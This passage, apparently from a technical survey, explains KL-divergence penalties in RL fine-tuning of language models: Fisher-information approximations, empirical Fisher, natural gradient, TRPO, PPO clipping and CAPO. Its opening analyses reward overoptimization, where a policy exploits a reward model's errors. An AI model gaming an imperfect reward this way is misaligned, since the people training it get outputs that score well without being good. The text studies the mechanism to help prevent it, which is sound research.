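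To see which case applies, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had written. The score distributions looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 1.9 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points.

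These models therefore seem safe from the construction, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. Light tails with independent errors should prevent overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality. They describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to ordinary responses that the proxy overrates, and stronger selection cannot find excellent ones.

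A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed construction, and developers can often bound the reward by clipping extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping can introduce its own error when the true objective has heavy tails. Trading profits have heavy tails, for example, and an agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

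## The second-order expansion and the Fisher information matrix

The square-root law for reward rests on the KL growing as the square of a small change in the policy. The same square appears when one follows the model's parameters. If training moves them from θ to θ + Δθ, then for small steps

KL(π_θ ‖ π_{θ+Δθ}) = ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ + O(‖Δθ‖³).

Here F is the Fisher information matrix of the starting policy, and the last term is an error that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the step. With the starting policy as the reference, the left side is the forward KL. Ronald Fisher introduced Fisher information in the 1920s to measure how much information data carry about an unknown parameter.

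### Deriving the quadratic form

Hold θ fixed and treat the divergence as a function of the step alone:

K(Δθ) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ log π_θ(y) − log π_{θ+Δθ}(y) ].

A second-order Taylor expansion needs the value of K at Δθ = 0, its gradient there, and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

The value is zero, because without a step the two policies are the same.

The gradient of K at Δθ = 0 is −E[s(y)], where s is the score. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, which makes the score average to zero. It also follows because K is never negative and reaches its minimum at Δθ = 0.

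The Hessian is −E[∇² log π_θ(y)]. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives

∇² log π_θ = ∇²π_θ/π_θ − s sᵀ.

Averaging over π_θ turns the first part into Σ ∇²π_θ = ∇²1 = 0. What remains is E[s sᵀ], which is F.

Hwang (2024) gives this derivation for a general probabilistic model in *FAdam*, and Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) give it for language models in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*. The derivation requires the log-probabilities to be smooth in θ and summation and differentiation to be interchangeable.

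The quadratic form Δθᵀ F Δθ equals E[(sᵀΔθ)²], where sᵀΔθ is, to first order, the change in a response's log-probability. The KL is therefore about half the mean squared change in log-probability. If a step changes the log-probability of a typical response by 0.1, the divergence is about 0.005 nats, and doubling the step raises it to about 0.02 nats.

The square roots of small divergences therefore add up along a straight path, as distances do. In the earlier yes-or-no example, adding the square roots of the two steps' divergences and squaring the result gives 0.083 nats, close to the true KL of 0.082 nats from the last model to the first.

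### The calculation in logits

At a single token position the expansion takes a form that one can work out by hand. Treat the logits z as the parameters. If softmax turns them into probabilities p, the score of token a is e_a − p, where e_a is a vector with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the outer product of this score with itself gives

F_z = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

For the reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the matrix is:

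| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| B | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| C | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

Every row sums to zero, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the policy unchanged. For a change δ in the logits,

δᵀ F_z δ = Σ p_a δ_a² − (Σ p_a δ_a)² = Var_p(δ), so KL ≈ ½ Var_p(δ).

Moving the policy from the reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) takes logit changes of −0.336, 0.405 and 0.693, the log-ratios of the new probabilities to the old. Their variance under the reference is 0.153, and the second-order approximation is half of that, 0.076 nats. The true values are 0.085 for KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) and 0.092 for KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

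A given logit change adds much less KL divergence where the policy is confident. For a yes-or-no choice where the policy says yes with probability p, the variance of the logit change is p(1 − p) times the squared change in the gap between the two logits, and the KL divergence is approximately half that variance. Widening the gap by 1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats at p = 0.5 and about 0.005 at p = 0.99.

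### Where the two directions part

Both directions of KL share the same quadratic term, as Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out. The difference between them starts at third order, and in logits one can compute it exactly. Let p_t be the policy with logits z + tδ. Its probabilities are proportional to p exp(tδ), which is the same exponential tilt as that of the optimal penalized policy, with δ in place of the reward and t in place of 1/β. Expanding log E_p[exp(tδ)] in powers of t gives

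KL(p ‖ p_t) = κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + …

KL(p_t ‖ p) = κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/3 + κ₄t⁴/8 + …

where κ₂ is the variance of δ under p, κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of δ from its mean, and κ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviation minus 3κ₂². In the three-token example κ₃ = 0.0596, κ₄ = −0.0191 and t = 1.

| Terms included | KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to second order | 0.0765 | 0.0765 |
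| Up to third order | 0.0864 | 0.0963 |
| Up to fourth order | 0.0856 | 0.0940 |
| Exact | 0.0851 | 0.0920 |

The third-order term cuts the error in the forward KL from 0.0087 to 0.0013 nats, and in the reverse KL from 0.0156 to 0.0043 nats.

The two directions differ because the Fisher matrix changes between the two policies. In logits both divergences are weighted integrals of the variance of δ along the path:

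KL(p ‖ p₁) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{p_t}(δ) dt, KL(p₁ ‖ p) = ∫₀¹ t Var_{p_t}(δ) dt.

The forward KL puts most weight on the variance near the reference, and the reverse KL on the variance near the trained policy. In the example, the variance rises from 0.153 at the reference to 0.194 at the trained policy, so the reverse KL is larger. Expanding around the trained policy instead of the reference gives a second-order estimate of 0.097 rather than 0.076.

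For any choice of parameters, KL(π_{θ+Δθ} ‖ π_θ) exceeds KL(π_θ ‖ π_{θ+Δθ}) by about one sixth of E[(sᵀΔθ)³]. This cubic average is the Amari–Chentsov tensor from information geometry, the study of probability models as curved spaces. *An approach to Fisher-Rao metric for infinite dimensional non-parametric information geometry* (2025) traces the asymmetry of KL to this tensor. The average is zero when the changes in log-probability are symmetric about zero, as they are for two normal distributions with equal variance, whose KL is the same in both directions.

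### Other divergences, and the bias of k2

The quadratic form isn't special to KL. Take any f-divergence with f(1) = 0, averaged over the old policy, and let r be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. If f is smooth, then near r = 1

f(r) ≈ f′(1)(r − 1) + ½ f″(1)(r − 1)².

The average of r − 1 is zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. To first order r − 1 is sᵀΔθ, so the average of its square is about Δθᵀ F Δθ, and

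D_f ≈ ½ f″(1) Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Schulman used this fact to explain the low bias of k2. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) states it in terms of the χ² divergence, the average of (r − 1)², and notes that every f-divergence with f″(1) > 0 is locally symmetric. *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) follows Amari's textbook convention, in which a "standard" f-divergence has f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 1, so the constant disappears. In this form, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) is the average of r − 1 − log r, the expression inside k3.

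On the three-token example, the divergences agree roughly once each is divided by its f″(1):

| Divergence from π_ref to π_θ | f″(1) | Value | Value ÷ f″(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | 1 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| χ² | 2 | 0.207 | 0.104 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ¼ | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Gaussian penalty | 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

At a tenth of this change in logits, every value in the last column comes within 4 percent of the quadratic form.

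The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages each policy's KL to the midpoint between them, which gives f″(1) = ¼. *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) lists ½, which is correct for the sum of the two KLs. The same paper extends the expansion to all orders in r − 1, provided the remainder stays bounded. For KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the series in r − 1 diverges if any token's probability more than doubles, and token C's probability in the example exactly doubles.

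The Gaussian penalty, ½(1 − exp(−(r − 1)²)), comes from *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It is not convex, so it is not strictly an f-divergence, but the expansion only uses its curvature at r = 1. Its quadratic form is the same as KL's, so it restrains a policy just as a KL penalty would for small updates. Far from the reference, the two penalties have almost opposite effects, because the Gaussian penalty levels off at ½ to let a policy leave its old behaviour when the evidence for doing so is strong and sustained.

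The Fisher matrix does not describe total variation, half the average of |r − 1|, because total variation is not smooth. It has a corner at r = 1, so it shrinks in proportion to the step rather than to the step's square.

The bias of k2 now has an exact form. Let ℓ = log(π_θ/π_ref) for a response that π_θ generated. The average of ℓ is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), and the average of a square is the variance plus the squared mean, so

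E[k2] = ½ E[ℓ²] = ½ Var(ℓ) + ½ KL².

The first term is the quadratic approximation in logits, expanded around the trained policy. In the three-token example, the two terms sum to 0.0968 + 0.0042 = 0.101, which matches the average of k2 found earlier. For Schulman's normal distributions, ½ Var(ℓ) equals the KL exactly, so the relative bias of k2 is KL/2. This formula predicts a bias of 25 percent at 0.5 nats and 0.25 percent at 0.005 nats, in line with his measurements.

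### From logits to parameters, and from tokens to responses

A training step changes parameters, and the network turns that into a change in logits. To first order the change is JΔθ, where the Jacobian J holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each parameter. Substituting it for δ gives

F = E[ Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J ], so KL ≈ ½ E[ Var_p(JΔθ) ],

with the outer average running over prefixes. This involves two separate approximations. One replaces the network by a linear function of its parameters, and the other replaces the KL between softmax outputs by its quadratic term. They can fail independently.

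For a whole response the score is the sum of the token scores, s = s₁ + s₂ + …, so E[s sᵀ] contains a cross term for every pair of positions. All the cross terms vanish. Take positions m < n, and fix the prefix h_n, which determines s_m. Given that prefix, s_n averages to zero over the next token, so E[s_m s_nᵀ] = 0. What remains is

F_seq = Σ_n E_{h_n ∼ π_θ}[ J_nᵀ (diag(p_n) − p_n p_nᵀ) J_n ],

the second-order counterpart of the chain rule for sequence KL. Melo and colleagues average over positions instead of summing, as do many who work with token-level penalties. For responses of 2,000 tokens, the two conventions differ by a factor of 2,000.

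The quadratic formula takes prefixes from the starting policy, whereas the exact reverse KL takes them from the new one. The resulting discrepancy is cubic in the step, because the token KLs are already quadratic and the prefix probabilities change linearly, but it can still be large when the step is large. In the two-token example, the policies disagree about the second token only after C. The formula gives 0.886 nats for the second token after C and 0.076 + 0.1 × 0.886 ≈ 0.165 nats for the response, while the response's true KL is 0.231 nats in the forward direction and 0.383 in the reverse. The formula underestimates the reverse KL partly because the trained policy generates C twice as often as the formula assumes.

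The Fisher information matrix has one row per model parameter, so it is too large to write out for a language model, but software can multiply it by a vector with moderate computation.

### The Fisher matrix and the Hessian of a loss

F equals the Hessian of the loss when the loss is an average of −log π_θ(y) over responses that the model generates. Fine-tuning averages over the responses in a dataset instead, and the Hessian of that loss can be very different from F. Researchers often describe F as the curvature of the training loss, and Hwang writes that it "is equivalent to the Hessian of the loss", which is true in the first case but not generally in the second.

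For one token with target y, the Hessian of −log π_θ(y) is

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_a (p_a − 1[a = y]) ∇²z_a,

where 1[a = y] is 1 for the target token and 0 for the others. The first part does not involve the target. Optimization researchers call it the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, and both Martens and Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that for softmax outputs it is the Fisher matrix. The second part multiplies the curvature of each logit by a residual, the gap between the model's probability and the target.

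The two matrices therefore coincide if the logits are linear in the parameters, as when only the last layer is trained, because ∇²z_a is then zero. They also coincide if the targets after each prefix follow the model's own distribution, because the residuals then average to zero. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the second case as a limit, in which F approaches the Hessian as the model approaches the true distribution. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between the matrices by the size of the individual residuals, so the gap is zero when the model fits the data perfectly. This guarantee is of limited use for a language model, because a perfect fit to one target means p = 1, where the variance is zero and F vanishes too.

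A model with a single parameter w shows how far apart they can be. The model answers yes or no, and the logit of yes is w². It answers yes 73 percent of the time at w = 1 and half the time at w = 0.

| | At w = 1 | At w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian of the loss, every target yes | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Hessian of the loss, every target no | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Hessian of the loss, targets drawn from the model | 0.79 | 0 |
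| Fisher matrix | 0.79 | 0 |

F depends only on the model and is never negative, whereas the Hessian depends on the data, as does its sign at w = 0.

The example also shows why a claim by Martens fails for networks with more than one trainable layer. The claim is that, for networks built from piecewise linear units, the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix wherever the Hessian exists. Two linear layers that both have weight w produce the logit w² when the input is 1. For fixed weights the output is linear in the input, but it is not linear in the weights, because weights in successive layers multiply each other.

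In reinforcement learning, the Hessian of the expected reward generally differs from F, and Melo and colleagues track the two separately. They point out that an update can move the policy a long way while barely changing the objective. If every response earned the same reward, for example, the objective would be flat in every direction, but F would be unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference policy does have F as its Hessian at the reference, so a penalty β KL has curvature βF there, whatever the architecture or data.

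### Where the approximation fails

The size of the step is the obvious limit. Multiplying the logit changes in the three-token example by a common factor gives:

| Multiple of the change | ½ Var | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.359 | 0.374 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 19.6 | 10.2 | 2.19 |

By the last row the policy nearly always writes C. The reference gives C a probability of 0.1, so the reverse KL cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The forward KL grows only in proportion to the multiple of the original change, while the quadratic approximation quadruples each time the change doubles. At four times the original change, the quadratic lies between the two true values, so an approximation that looks accurate for one direction of the KL may be poor for the other.

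The approximation can also be far too low, which is the more worrying error for aligned models. Suppose that a model begins its reply to a request with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time, and that fine-tuning lowers this probability, p, to 50 percent. The gap between the two logits falls by 6.9. The variance at the starting point is 0.999 × 0.001 × 6.9², and the quadratic approximation is half of this, or 0.024 nats. The true forward KL is 0.69 nats and the reverse KL is 2.76. The approximation is too low because p(1 − p) rises from 0.001 to 0.25 during fine-tuning, and a Fisher matrix computed at the aligned model does not account for that rise. Expanding around the fine-tuned model instead gives 5.96 nats, which overestimates both divergences. Such errors should be worst where a policy is most confident, which is often where safety training has had the most effect.

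F can also be zero in some directions. Since Δθᵀ F Δθ is the average of (sᵀΔθ)², it is zero only if the step leaves every response's log-probability unchanged to first order. Sometimes the policy stays the same. For example, in a network with rectified linear units, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it has no effect on any output. In other cases the policy changes, but only at higher order.

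The model with logit w² does this at w = 0. There the derivative of the logit, 2w, is zero, and so is F. The exact divergence is

KL(π₀ ‖ π_w) = log cosh(w²/2) ≈ w⁴/8.

The KL divergence is 0.0078 nats at w = 0.5 and 0.120 nats at w = 1, but the quadratic formula gives zero for both. The error comes from replacing the network by its linear approximation, not from the softmax. The logit changes by w², and ½ × ¼ × (w²)² correctly gives w⁴/8. A researcher can avoid the error by running both models on the same prefixes and taking half the variance of the measured change in logits.

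This case also exposes a slip in the derivation by Melo and colleagues, who give what they present as an exact remainder for the expansion:

∫₀¹ (1 − τ) Δθᵀ [ F(θ + τΔθ) − F(θ) ] Δθ dτ.

The second derivative of K averages −∇² log π_{θ+τΔθ} over the starting policy, whereas F(θ + τΔθ) averages it over the policy at that point on the path. The two are equal when the parameters are the logits, because the second derivative of log π then does not depend on which token occurs. For the logit w², the paper's formula gives w⁴/12 where it should give w⁴/8. The paper's conclusion that the error is of cubic order still holds, given enough smoothness.

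Exact zeros may be rare in a trained model, but a Fisher value close to zero is misleading in the same way. At w = 0.1 the Fisher value is 0.01, so the second-order approximation gives 0.005 nats for a step to w = 1.1, while the true divergence is 0.170 nats.

Estimating F from a limited set of prompts creates many more flat directions. Martens notes that the rank of such an estimate is at most the number of inputs times the rank of the output's Fisher matrix, which for softmax is one less than the vocabulary size. With 10,000 prefixes as inputs and a vocabulary of 130,000, the rank is at most 1.3 billion, so a model with 7 billion parameters has at least 5.7 billion independent directions in which the estimate is zero. A step along one of these directions leaves the policy unchanged to first order on those prefixes but may change it substantially on others.

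Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers models whose Fisher matrix is degenerate, including neural networks. It measures how much of parameter space lies within a given KL of a policy, rather than how steeply the KL rises. For an ordinary model with d parameters, the volume of parameters within ε nats of the policy shrinks as ε^(d/2). For a singular model it shrinks as ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where the learning coefficient λ is at most d/2. For a binary choice with logit w, λ is ½, and all values of |w| up to about 0.0003 lie within 10⁻⁸ nats of the policy at w = 0. If the logit is w² instead, λ is ¼ and the range extends to about 0.017. This range is about 60 times wider, and its width shrinks as ε^(1/4) rather than ε^(1/2), so no rescaled quadratic form can match it as ε changes.

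Degenerate directions can also interact. Suppose that the logit is the product ab, where a is the weight into a hidden unit and b the weight out of it, and that both start at zero. Then F is zero in every direction. Moving either weight alone to 1 leaves the policy unchanged, but moving both gives a KL of 0.120 nats. After a alone has moved, the model's outputs are unchanged, but its Fisher value for b has risen from 0 to 0.25. Two models can therefore behave identically on every prompt, yet the same later change to their weights can change the behavior of only one.

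## Computing the Fisher matrix and limiting a training step with it

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes an entry, it would fill about 98 million terabytes, and using its symmetry would only halve that. A developer can estimate the divergence caused by one known step Δθ from only the logit changes JΔθ at a sample of prefixes. Finding the best step, or storing a penalty for a long fine-tuning run, requires more information about F, so developers use a substitute for the full matrix.

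### Substitutes for the full matrix

The table compares the substitutes for a single weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 17 million weights.

| Substitute | Numbers stored | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| One block per layer | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | Interactions between layers |
| Kronecker factors | 3.4 × 10⁷ | Also the link between a layer's inputs and its gradients |
| Diagonal | 1.7 × 10⁷ | All interactions between weights |
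| Random projection to 10,000 dimensions | 10⁸ | Detail finer than the projection's noise |
| Matrix-vector products | 1.7 × 10⁷ per vector | Nothing on the sampled prompts, but each product covers one direction |

The *diagonal* approximation keeps only the average squared score of each weight, so its estimate can depend on how the policy is parameterized. In the three-token example, moving the policy from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives a quadratic estimate of 0.076 nats with the full matrix. For the same change, the diagonal gives 0.047 nats if all three logits are parameters and 0.092 if the logit of A is fixed at zero and only the other two can move.

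Hwang justifies keeping only the diagonal of F with a result by Amari and others that the off-diagonal entries are smaller than the diagonal ones by a factor of about √n, where n is the size of the matrix. But there are about n times as many off-diagonal entries, so although they mostly cancel for a step in a random direction, they can outweigh the diagonal for a step that lines up with them. A training step may well line up with them, because it is built from the same kinds of gradient as F. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) found non-diagonal structure in four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, using an approximation whose memory grows linearly with model size. Its layer-level curvature values also correlated strongly with how sensitive each layer was to having its weights rounded or deleted.

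Keeping a full *block* for each layer fixes this within a layer but not between layers. In the model whose logit is ab, with the two weights in different layers and both equal to 1, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes the logit by only 0.01, so the divergence is about 0.00001 nats. The estimate from the separate blocks is 0.002, which is 200 times too high. If both weights rise by 0.1, the estimate is about half the true divergence.

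*Kronecker factorization* (K-FAC) makes the blocks practical to compute. The gradient for a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC averages the outer product of the input with itself, does the same for the output gradient, and approximates the layer's block as the Kronecker product of the two averages. This would be exact if inputs and output gradients were independent. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and re-estimates the curvature along each. According to *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026), Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to trace the influence of training examples in models with tens of billions of parameters, with some loss of exactness. The output layer is difficult to handle because, with a vocabulary of 130,000, one of its two factors has 17 billion entries.

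A *random projection* reduces each score to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix with k rows. This preserves inner products with an error of about 1/√k of their largest possible value, or 1 percent at k = 10,000. In a space of billions of dimensions, however, a step is usually almost perpendicular to any given score. If the true inner product is 0.1 percent of its maximum, the error is ten times the true value, and the squared terms in the quadratic form are about 100 times too large. Projection is therefore better for comparing scores with one another than for finding steps that barely change the policy.

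*Matrix-vector products* avoid forming F. To compute Fv, software pushes v forward through the network to get Jv, multiplies the result by diag(p) − ppᵀ at each position, and sends that backward through the network. This takes a few passes through the model. At large scale, training software splits the parameters among many processors, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* notes that a naive product requires a resource-intensive gathering of all the parameters. That paper also cites HessFormer, a 2025 tool that estimated how curvature is spread over directions in models of 10 to 70 billion parameters. HessFormer measured the Hessian of the loss, which does not equal F in general.

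### The empirical Fisher

All of these substitutes need scores, which must be computed on outputs sampled from the model itself. Many implementations use the targets in a dataset instead. This gives the *empirical Fisher*, the average outer product of the gradients of log π_θ(y) over those targets y. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it is not a sampling estimate of F. Some statisticians also use the term for F computed on a sample of inputs.

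For a yes-or-no choice in which the model assigns probability p to the dataset's target, the Fisher information of the logit is p(1 − p), while the empirical Fisher information is (1 − p)².

| Probability of the dataset's target | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The empirical Fisher is therefore small where the model fits the data well and large where it fits them poorly. The two matrices agree if the targets appear as often as the model predicts. Kunstner and colleagues explain that this requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data relative to its capacity. They think both are unlikely for large networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. With such a fit, the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero at the minimum, but the Hessian generally does not.

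The difference matters most when measuring divergence, because only F belongs in the quadratic approximation to KL. It can also matter in optimization. Kunstner and colleagues compared steps computed with each matrix on simple regression and classification problems. On one classification dataset the empirical version worked well, but on a house-price regression its steps pointed almost opposite to those from F. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* also describes the empirical version as considerably less useful than F as a curvature matrix.

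Hwang replies that these counterexamples involve only continuous distributions, and that the success of Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, shows that the empirical Fisher is adequate for discrete ones. This reply is weak because Kunstner and colleagues' examples include logistic regression, whose output is discrete, and the example in the table above is discrete too. Adam also divides by the square root of its squared-gradient average, not by the average itself, so its success is little evidence that the empirical Fisher is adequate. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that such methods may work because they take smaller steps where gradients are noisy.

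An unbiased estimate of F can take no more computation than one based on dataset targets. It uses the same backward pass, but with an output sampled from the model's own distribution in place of the dataset's target. For a language model, this can mean sampling one next token at each position of a text. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) samples whole responses from the current policy, averages the score over a batch of B prompts, squares each entry and multiplies by B. This gives the diagonal of F on average, but only because scores average to zero under the model's own distribution. With dataset targets, the same calculation adds B times the square of the mean gradient.

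The paper used these estimates to measure curvature for each prompt. They correlated with the variance of the prompt's reward at the same checkpoint but not at a different one, which suggests the estimates go out of date as training changes the parameters.

### The natural-gradient step

With F, or something close to it, a developer can ask for the step that raises reward the most within a fixed divergence. Let g be the gradient of expected reward. For a small step the reward rises by about gᵀΔθ, so the problem is to

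maximize gᵀΔθ subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ε.

At the best step, the gradient of the reward is proportional to the gradient of the constraint, so g = λFΔθ for some positive λ, and Δθ = F⁻¹g/λ. Putting this into the constraint gives gᵀF⁻¹g/(2λ²) = ε, which fixes λ. The result is

Δθ = √( 2ε / gᵀF⁻¹g ) · F⁻¹g.

The direction F⁻¹g is the *natural gradient*, which Shun-ichi Amari brought into machine learning in the 1990s. *Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained* (van Heeswijk, 2022) describes it as taking smaller steps where the policy is sensitive to parameter changes and larger steps where it is not. The formula requires F to have an inverse, but F usually has flat directions, so implementations add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, which is called damping.

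The predicted gain is √(2ε · gᵀF⁻¹g), which resembles the square-root law for reward. Here gᵀF⁻¹g is the part of the reward's variance that a linear combination of the scores can reproduce. It cannot exceed Var(R), so a network's limited parameters can lower the predicted gain but not raise it.

The three-token example has two free parameters if the logit of A stays at zero. With rewards 0, 1 and 2,

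F = [ 0.16, −0.02 ; −0.02, 0.09 ], g = (0.12, 0.16), F⁻¹g = (1, 2).

The natural gradient raises each logit in proportion to its reward, as the optimal penalized policy does, and gᵀF⁻¹g = 0.44, which is the full variance of the reward. A step along the ordinary gradient (0.12, 0.16) would gain about 3 percent less reward at the same estimated KL. This gap depends on the units of the parameters. If the second parameter were the logit of C divided by ten, the ordinary gradient would gain 19 percent less than the natural gradient, while the natural gradient would still produce the same policy.

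Because this example is small, the true divergences are easy to compute and compare with the limit.

| Limit ε | True KL(old ‖ new) | True KL(new ‖ old) | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0107 | 0.0113 | 0.094 | 0.103 |
| 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.140 | 0.297 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 1.27 |

Every step exceeds its KL limit. In the direction that the constraint measures, the excess is 7 percent at ε = 0.01 and 40 percent at ε = 1. As before, this happens because F is computed at the starting point and doesn't include the rise in variance along the step.

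A confident policy can exceed the limit by much more. Take the earlier model that refuses a request 99.9 percent of the time, and suppose the reward favours answering. The Fisher value is so small that a limit of 0.01 nats allows the gap between the two logits to shrink by 4.5. The model then answers 8 percent of the time. The true KL(old ‖ new) is 0.079 nats, about 8 times the limit, and the true KL(new ‖ old) is 0.28 nats, about 28 times the limit.

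### Checking the step, or clipping it

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, corrects such errors by checking each proposed step. It computes F⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only matrix-vector products, and proposes the full step. It then evaluates the new policy on the sampled data. If the measured KL exceeds the limit or the estimated reward has not improved, it shortens the step and tries again. In the refusal example, halving the step once is enough because it brings KL(old ‖ new) down to 0.006. This *line search* corrects the length of the step but not its direction, and it checks the divergence only on the prompts in the batch.

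Melo and colleagues attribute TRPO's rarity in language-model training to memory and compute requirements they call prohibitive. Conjugate gradient keeps five vectors as long as the parameter list, which take up 140 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers. TRPO runs ten conjugate gradient iterations, each requiring about as much computation as a backward pass, and every trial in the line search needs another forward pass over the batch. Adam already keeps two vectors of that length, so memory is perhaps less of an obstacle than the repeated passes.

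PPO dispenses with F. For each sampled token let r be its new probability divided by its old one, and let Adv be its advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

min( r · Adv, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Adv ),

with c often set to 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20 percent more likely, raising it further adds nothing to the objective, so that token's gradient vanishes. The same happens once a token with negative advantage has become 20 percent less likely. Gradients from other tokens can still push either one past its boundary.

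The same clip range permits much more divergence for some tokens than for others. In the refusal example, an answering token with positive advantage can rise from a probability of 0.001 to 0.0012 before clipping stops it, a divergence of about 0.00002 nats. If the sampled token is instead a refusal with negative advantage, its probability can fall from 0.999 to 0.799, a divergence of 0.22 nats, which is more than 10,000 times as large.

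Liu and colleagues attribute PPO's failures on sequences of changing tasks to its disregard of curvature. In a series of increasingly hard game levels, PPO solved each level when trained on it alone but collapsed when trained on them in order. Widening the clip range did not help, but adding a KL or χ² penalty did. In a later test in the same paper, however, training collapsed with each of three fixed KL weights and with a decaying one, so the role of curvature in these failures remains unsettled.

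Melo and colleagues trained language models with several clip ranges, reusing each batch two or five times. The usual range of 0.2 did not prevent collapse. Narrower ranges made training more stable but lowered accuracy, especially with five uses.

### How much the approximation matters in practice

*Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Gebotys, Wong and Clausi, 2022) compared five versions of the natural gradient on seven simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the table, a score of 100 would mean the best result on every task, and time is relative to the diagonal version.

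| Version | Average score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 12.5 | 1.00 |
| K-FAC | 29.0 | 1.01 |
| EK-FAC | 61.9 | 1.02 |
| Matrix-vector products (as in TRPO) | 68.7 | 1.01 |
| TENGraD (exact blocks) | 85.7 | 1.43 |

The diagonal version was by far the least stable and diverged on some tasks. TENGraD was slow because it computes each layer's block exactly, using a matrix whose size depends on the batch size instead of the number of weights. It ran out of memory at the batch size of 15,000 that the others used, so it trained on batches of 6,000 and made more updates for the same amount of data. It reportedly still scored highest after the other versions' batch sizes were tuned.

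TENGraD scored higher than matrix-vector products even though it discards the interactions between layers that they preserve, so the ranking does not simply follow how much of F each version keeps. The policies had only 64 units in each hidden layer, and the study measured training results without comparing estimated and true KL. The study is good evidence against relying on the diagonal for small control policies, but weaker evidence about language models.

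Melo and colleagues tested a quadratic estimate in language-model training. Their method, curvature-aware policy optimization (CAPO), computes the Fisher term for the output layer only. The logits are linear in that layer's weights, so linearizing the network in those weights adds no error, but the estimate ignores changes in the layers below. Sampling usually draws from a few dozen likely tokens, so the calculation can skip the rest of the vocabulary.

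For each sampled token, CAPO computes the Adam step Δθ that this token alone would cause in the output layer. It estimates the resulting divergence as ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, and the change in reward from the gradient and the Hessian. If either estimate falls outside its limits, CAPO drops the token from the update. The divergence limit was 10⁻⁴ nats.

The CAPO experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics with five random seeds. With a learning rate five times the usual one and a batch one-twelfth the size, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, all collapsed and ended below the starting model, while CAPO remained stable. CAPO needed 30 times fewer responses than GRPO at its usual cautious settings on the training benchmark, and 9 times fewer on the average of eight tests. It dropped at most about 8 percent of tokens early on and under 2 percent later, and added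 less than 3 percent to the running time.

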